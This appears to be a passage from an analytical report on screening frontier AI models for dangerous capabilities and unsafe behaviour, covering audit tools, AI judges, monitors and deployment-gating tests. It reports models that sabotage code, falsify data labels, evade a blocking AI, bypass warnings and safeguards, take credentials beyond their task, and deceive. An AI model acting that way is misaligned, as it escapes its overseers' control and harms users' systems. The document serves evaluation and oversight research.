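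The 2024 defense was reasonable for models clearly below the danger level, but a developer can't use it when it no longer knows how far below that level its model is. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June with Claude Mythos 5. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR concluded that these tasks could not provide an upper limit.

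Barnett and Thiergart would say that no set of tasks can prove that a model lacks an ability. This is logically right, but requiring such proof would prevent a developer from clearing even a model that can barely write a sentence. If a model fails the tasks by a wide margin, the ability can be too unlikely to be worth an expensive test.

Another objection is that companies often don't explain why their results indicate safety. Critics complained in 2025 that Google DeepMind had found no dangerous chemical or biological ability in Gemini 2.5 Pro but had published scores from only six multiple-choice tests, with no human results for comparison. When Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4, it repeatedly noted that the model was weaker than Opus 4, which the company had just placed under stronger protections. But Sonnet 4 could be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

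These complaints are about undisclosed margins and don't rule out certifying in principle. A screen can reasonably clear a small model well below the threshold, or a minor update to a model that has recently passed a deep test. A new frontier model should get the deep test unless its developers can say how far the model is below the threshold and how they know.

### When to override a clean result

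Doctors don't let a normal result on spirometry, or any other screen, override everything else they know. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives an example from heart disease. People who pass an exercise stress test usually don't have their coronary arteries X-rayed, but they may if other signs point to disease.

Several things could count as symptoms in a model:

- It causes a serious incident, or nearly does. A model that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, needs expert testing whatever its scores.
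- A user or outside researcher gets it to do something that its scores suggest it can't.
- It does unexpectedly well on a test in a related field.
- A deep test finds a dangerous ability in a close relative that the same screen had cleared.

A developer should write down such a list before it has a particular model to release, and let people outside the product team invoke it. Otherwise, staff may decide under pressure that each odd event has an innocent explanation.

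In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects the leading companies to use this kind of judgment in both directions. He thinks they would treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it were technically below it. He also expects them to change the threshold, or find another way to ignore the result, if a model technically crossed but seemed harmless. He would rather they honored thresholds even when they thought a crossing shouldn't count.

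The medical override works in only one direction. A doctor who sees symptoms adds a test after a normal result, but doesn't dismiss an abnormal result because the patient looks well. A developer that follows the same rule will sometimes run an unnecessary deep test, but it can't use its own discretion to dismiss a flag.

### How long a clean result lasts

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how testing falls behind AI progress. Danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and the real level rises by one unit at each step. Evaluators see only the highest level that some test has demonstrated, so they can underestimate the danger but never overestimate it.

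If tests detect a crossing at a constant rate *k* per unit past the threshold, a model *d* units past it has an e^(−*kd*) chance of not yet having been detected. At one unit past the threshold, that chance is 61 percent when *k* is 0.5 and 14 percent when *k* is 2.

Bova and colleagues compared good tests with weaker ones that detected danger at a quarter of the rate. They also examined what would happen if evaluators had hardly any tests for levels above 6:

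| Tests available | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good tests at every level | Almost none | 0.5 units |
| Weaker tests at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 units |
| Good tests up to level 6, hardly any above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 units |
| Weaker tests up to level 6, hardly any above | 40% | 1.27 units |

When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above level 6, where there were hardly any tests, the chance of missing the crossing rose past 80 percent. Concentrating the tests at the dangerous end also worked poorly, because it left evaluators with little idea how close models were getting. They recommend spreading effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

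The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out false alarms. It measures delay in units of progress rather than months, which is its most useful feature for setting retest intervals. If Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, as METR estimated, six months now covers about as much progress as a year used to, so a fixed interval gives less protection than it did.

Evaluators can therefore use the margin to set the expiry date. If improvements in tools and prompts added 2.5 points a month, the model with 15 points to spare could go six months without a retest. At 5 points a month, it could go only three. The model with 3 points to spare would need a retest in about five weeks even at the slower rate, so it would make more sense to give it the deep test right away.

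A simple screen is easier to repeat than a full evaluation, so a developer could run it monthly and reserve the full evaluation for models whose margins were shrinking. Published weights need a wider margin from the start, because the developer can't recall them.

An early warning also has to change what the developer does. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning as one barrier, in which staff facing a deadline dismiss a warning as a false positive and spend their remaining effort justifying that decision.

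### How to word a clean result

A clean result should come with enough detail for a reader to judge how much to rely on it. METR's summary for Mythos 5 is a good start. METR describes the tests, says that they set no upper limit, and concludes that the model is "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It adds that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

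For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also listed its evidence, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model. METR disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text.

The Mythos 5 summary gives no numerical margin or expiry date. A developer using a screen with a numerical cut-off could include both. For the invented model that scored 30, the statement might read:

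> Between November 2 and November 20, 2026, two teams tested version 3 of this model on 200 written questions about growing viruses. They removed its refusals and gave it internet access. Its best score was 30 percent, and our cut-off is 60. We allow 5 points for chance and 10 for better prompts and tools, which leaves a margin of 15. More attempts did not raise the score. These questions do not measure laboratory skill, and the result does not cover versions that anyone has trained further. Deep tests of 30 randomly chosen models that this screen had cleared found no dangerous ones, but with a sample that small, up to 10 percent of the models it clears could still be dangerous. We are releasing this version through our own servers without extra biological safeguards. This clearance expires on May 20, 2027. We will retest sooner if we change the model or its tools, if a user shows us an ability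 that this score would not predict, or if a deep test finds a dangerous ability in a related model.

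## Screening for unsafe behaviour rather than capability

A clearance like the one above covers what a model can do, but a developer also needs to know what the model will do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Testers therefore need to measure how often bad behavior happens and in what settings, rather than seek the model's best performance as they would when looking for a dangerous ability. A scenario built to provoke the behavior can't show how common it is, just as a methacholine challenge test shows that a patient's airways can tighten but not how many asthma attacks the patient has in a month.

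One clear instance proves that a behavior can occur. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers. Any number of runs without such behavior would only limit how common it can be in the settings tested.

The setting makes a great difference, as results that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor show:

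| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked an off-limits target planted near a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a second AI that had blocked its command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier in an office task | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research project (tested by Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Drew a serious flag in a replayed coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

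Astra's rate of misbehaviour ranges from zero to 19 percent, so no single figure summarises it. Its advantage over Sol also varies, from about twofold in the last row to about 200-fold in the row above it.

AISI gave Astra a different set of simulated hacking challenges, in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs. A tester who ran only the stricter version 100 times would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no malicious action.

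### An automated audit, step by step

Researchers need many scenarios, and building each one by hand is slow. Anthropic released a free tool called Petri in October 2025 that hands most of the work to AI models:

1. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. For example, an AI agent is summarizing a company's documents and comes across evidence of wrongdoing.
2. An AI *auditor* makes a plan, invents the company, its staff and its files, and sends the first message to the model under test.
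3. The model acts. The auditor makes up a result for each tool the model uses, and can return to an earlier point to try another approach. By default, a conversation can last 30 turns, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation.
4. An AI *judge* scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other kinds of bad behavior.
5. People read the transcripts that the judge found most concerning.

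In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 such situations on 14 models. The last step mattered because some models tried to report their fictional employer for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. A high whistleblowing score would be accurate in those cases, but someone has to look at the scenario to learn that the model was reacting to a familiar kind of story rather than to any harm.

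Researchers use Petri to discover bad behavior and a companion tool, Bloom, to measure a behavior they have already identified. Bloom generates many scenarios around that behavior, scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and reports the share that score at least 7. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since combined the two tools and handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral.

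Audit scores can rank two models that faced the same scenarios, but they don't measure how often a model misbehaves in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the scores depend on how many of the scenarios give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and that number is "largely arbitrary."

### How often the judge is right

The AI judge is itself a screen, and human review is the confirmatory test. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with scores from 11 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second, at 0.75. Opus and the humans agreed most on very low and very high scores, and disagreed mostly about technical transcripts and borderline behaviour.

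These are good results from a small sample. They may also overstate how well the two Claude models perform, because Gupta and colleagues refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes.

In a second check, Gupta and colleagues planted ten different quirks in models, and Bloom could tell the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, and when they read the transcripts they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. A weak auditor affects the result much as a spirometry technician who doesn't coach the patient does. With GPT-5 as auditor, one quirk raised the average score by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 with other auditors.

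The share of flags that are false depends on how rare the behaviour is, so a correlation alone doesn't give it. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones, and 100 transcripts in 100,000 are bad. It flags 90 bad transcripts and 999 good ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags are correct. The judge is still useful, because people can read 1,089 transcripts much more easily than 100,000. But publishing the 1,089 flags as a count of misbehaviour would overstate it about elevenfold.

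The percentage of transcripts on which the judge and reader agree would hide the problem. On those 100,000 transcripts, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect human reader 99.9 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often report *kappa*, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave AI agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong answers. One kind of automatic label, which recorded whether the agent had checked the calculator's work, had a kappa of only 0.29. Some agents quietly replaced a wrong number with the right one, but the label recorded no check because they had not used the calculator again. Fixed rules produced these labels, so the figure doesn't apply to AI judges like Bloom's,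 but an AI judge could make the same kind of mistake if its instructions described the behavior too narrowly.

### Replaying 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI has another method, *deployment simulation*, which uses past conversations with real users instead of invented scenarios. It removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write its own. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators usually can't do this because the conversations are private.

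OpenAI tested the method by registering predictions of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), when the real rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. For smaller changes, simpler forecasts outperformed the simulation more often than the reverse.

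To evaluate Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding tool. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redid the last turn of every task, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. An AI monitor then graded their actions from 0 to 4. Level 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it.

Astra received 34 level 3 flags and Sol received 73. If the two models had been equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand tries. The difference was about as large when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested. Astra also received minor flags on fewer tasks, 13.6 percent compared with 19.5 percent for Sol, although it received more of them for searching for passwords and other credentials.

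This is good evidence that the monitor flags Astra less often on this kind of work. It is weaker evidence that Astra behaves twice as well, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 107 serious flags people confirmed. Apart from those raised in tests that OpenAI staged to check the monitor, all of its level 4 flags have been false.

False flags could make the gap between the models look smaller or larger than it is. If 30 of each model's flags were false, the true counts would be 43 for Sol and 4 for Astra, a drop of about 90 percent. If all of Astra's flags were right but 39 of Sol's were wrong, both models would have 34. Missed acts could also distort the gap, because the monitor relies on each model's written reasoning, and one model may write down less than the other. If the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's serious acts but only 40 percent of Astra's, the true counts would be about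 91 and 85.

People could easily read all 107 flagged transcripts and rule out the false alarms. Misses would be much harder to count, because serious acts are so rare that a random sample of 1,000 unflagged tasks would probably contain none.

Readers would also have to agree on what counts as unsafe. OpenAI published four of Astra's flagged cases. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. That looks like clear overreach. In another, the user asked for emergency changes to go live directly from unreviewed code, and Astra altered a safeguard that blocked this. I find that case harder to judge, since the user had asked for what the safeguard was meant to prevent.

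### From a clean test to a million tasks a day

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and finds no unsafe actions. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for audits, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If users give the model a million tasks a day, that allows up to about 300 unsafe actions a day. The real number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one a day would take about three million tests with no unsafe actions.

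That calculation assumes a perfect judge. If the judge misses a quarter of bad acts, the limit rises to 4 in 10,000, or 400 a day.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The typical estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5 simulations was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by about 10, according to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). If bad acts were ten times as common in real use as in the tests, 400 a day would become 4,000. Running more tests of the same kind would not reduce this error, because they would all differ from real use in the same way.

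The difference between a test and real use can be large. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an AI judge pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri coding audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. The judge chose the audit 4.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Giving the auditor real code, tools and instructions raised the figure to 32.8 percent. In a similar comparison, Astra's replayed coding tasks reached 42.6 percent, but those came from OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI warns that they don't directly measure safety among outside users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also identifies tasks that use tools as the hardest to simulate, because the right response depends on files and services outside the conversation.

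A less realistic test isn't always misleading. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks at about the same rate whether or not the audit was realistic, though they caution that results might differ for other models and tasks.

Realistic scenarios can also cause a screen to miss unsafe behaviour. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more lifelike, it placed the opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Some models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, and Anthropic found that a likely reason was their failure to notice the opportunity. Testers should count a run as clean only if the model had a real chance to misbehave.

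### Alignment tests as a gate

Developers usually respond to a dangerous capability by putting safeguards around the model. When a model behaves badly, they can also retrain it or refuse to use it. OpenAI now runs *blocking* alignment tests on Astra models, which a model must pass before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. A model that passes then goes through a period of restricted use. The tests come before internal use because an agent working on a company's systems can do damage long before any customer sees it.

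The restricted period is needed because pre-deployment tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks, which was first used by a limited group of employees. During that use, the model failed in ways the pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and oversight, and then restored limited access. Real use by a small group therefore served as a second tier of testing after the pre-deployment tests.

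OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because alignment tests showed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model showed a high level of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back with them.

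If the tests were wrong about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI bore most of the loss because it gave up a product it could have sold. Wrongly clearing a model, however, mainly harms people outside the company. A developer should therefore be willing to hold back a model on evidence too weak to prove misconduct.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its duty seriously but argues that a private company should not make such decisions. The argument is stronger for models that pass. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed, but if a model barely passes, outsiders won't know how close it came to failing unless the company publishes both its threshold and the model's score.

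A gate also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer whose model fails will train it to do better, and if the training resembles the test, the next model may pass without behaving any better elsewhere. OpenAI built two of its tests, on blocked commands and on warnings, only after Astra's training had finished. Astra had no failures on the first but worked around 19 percent of the warnings in the second. Once developers have used a test's results to improve a model, they need new scenarios to judge the next one.
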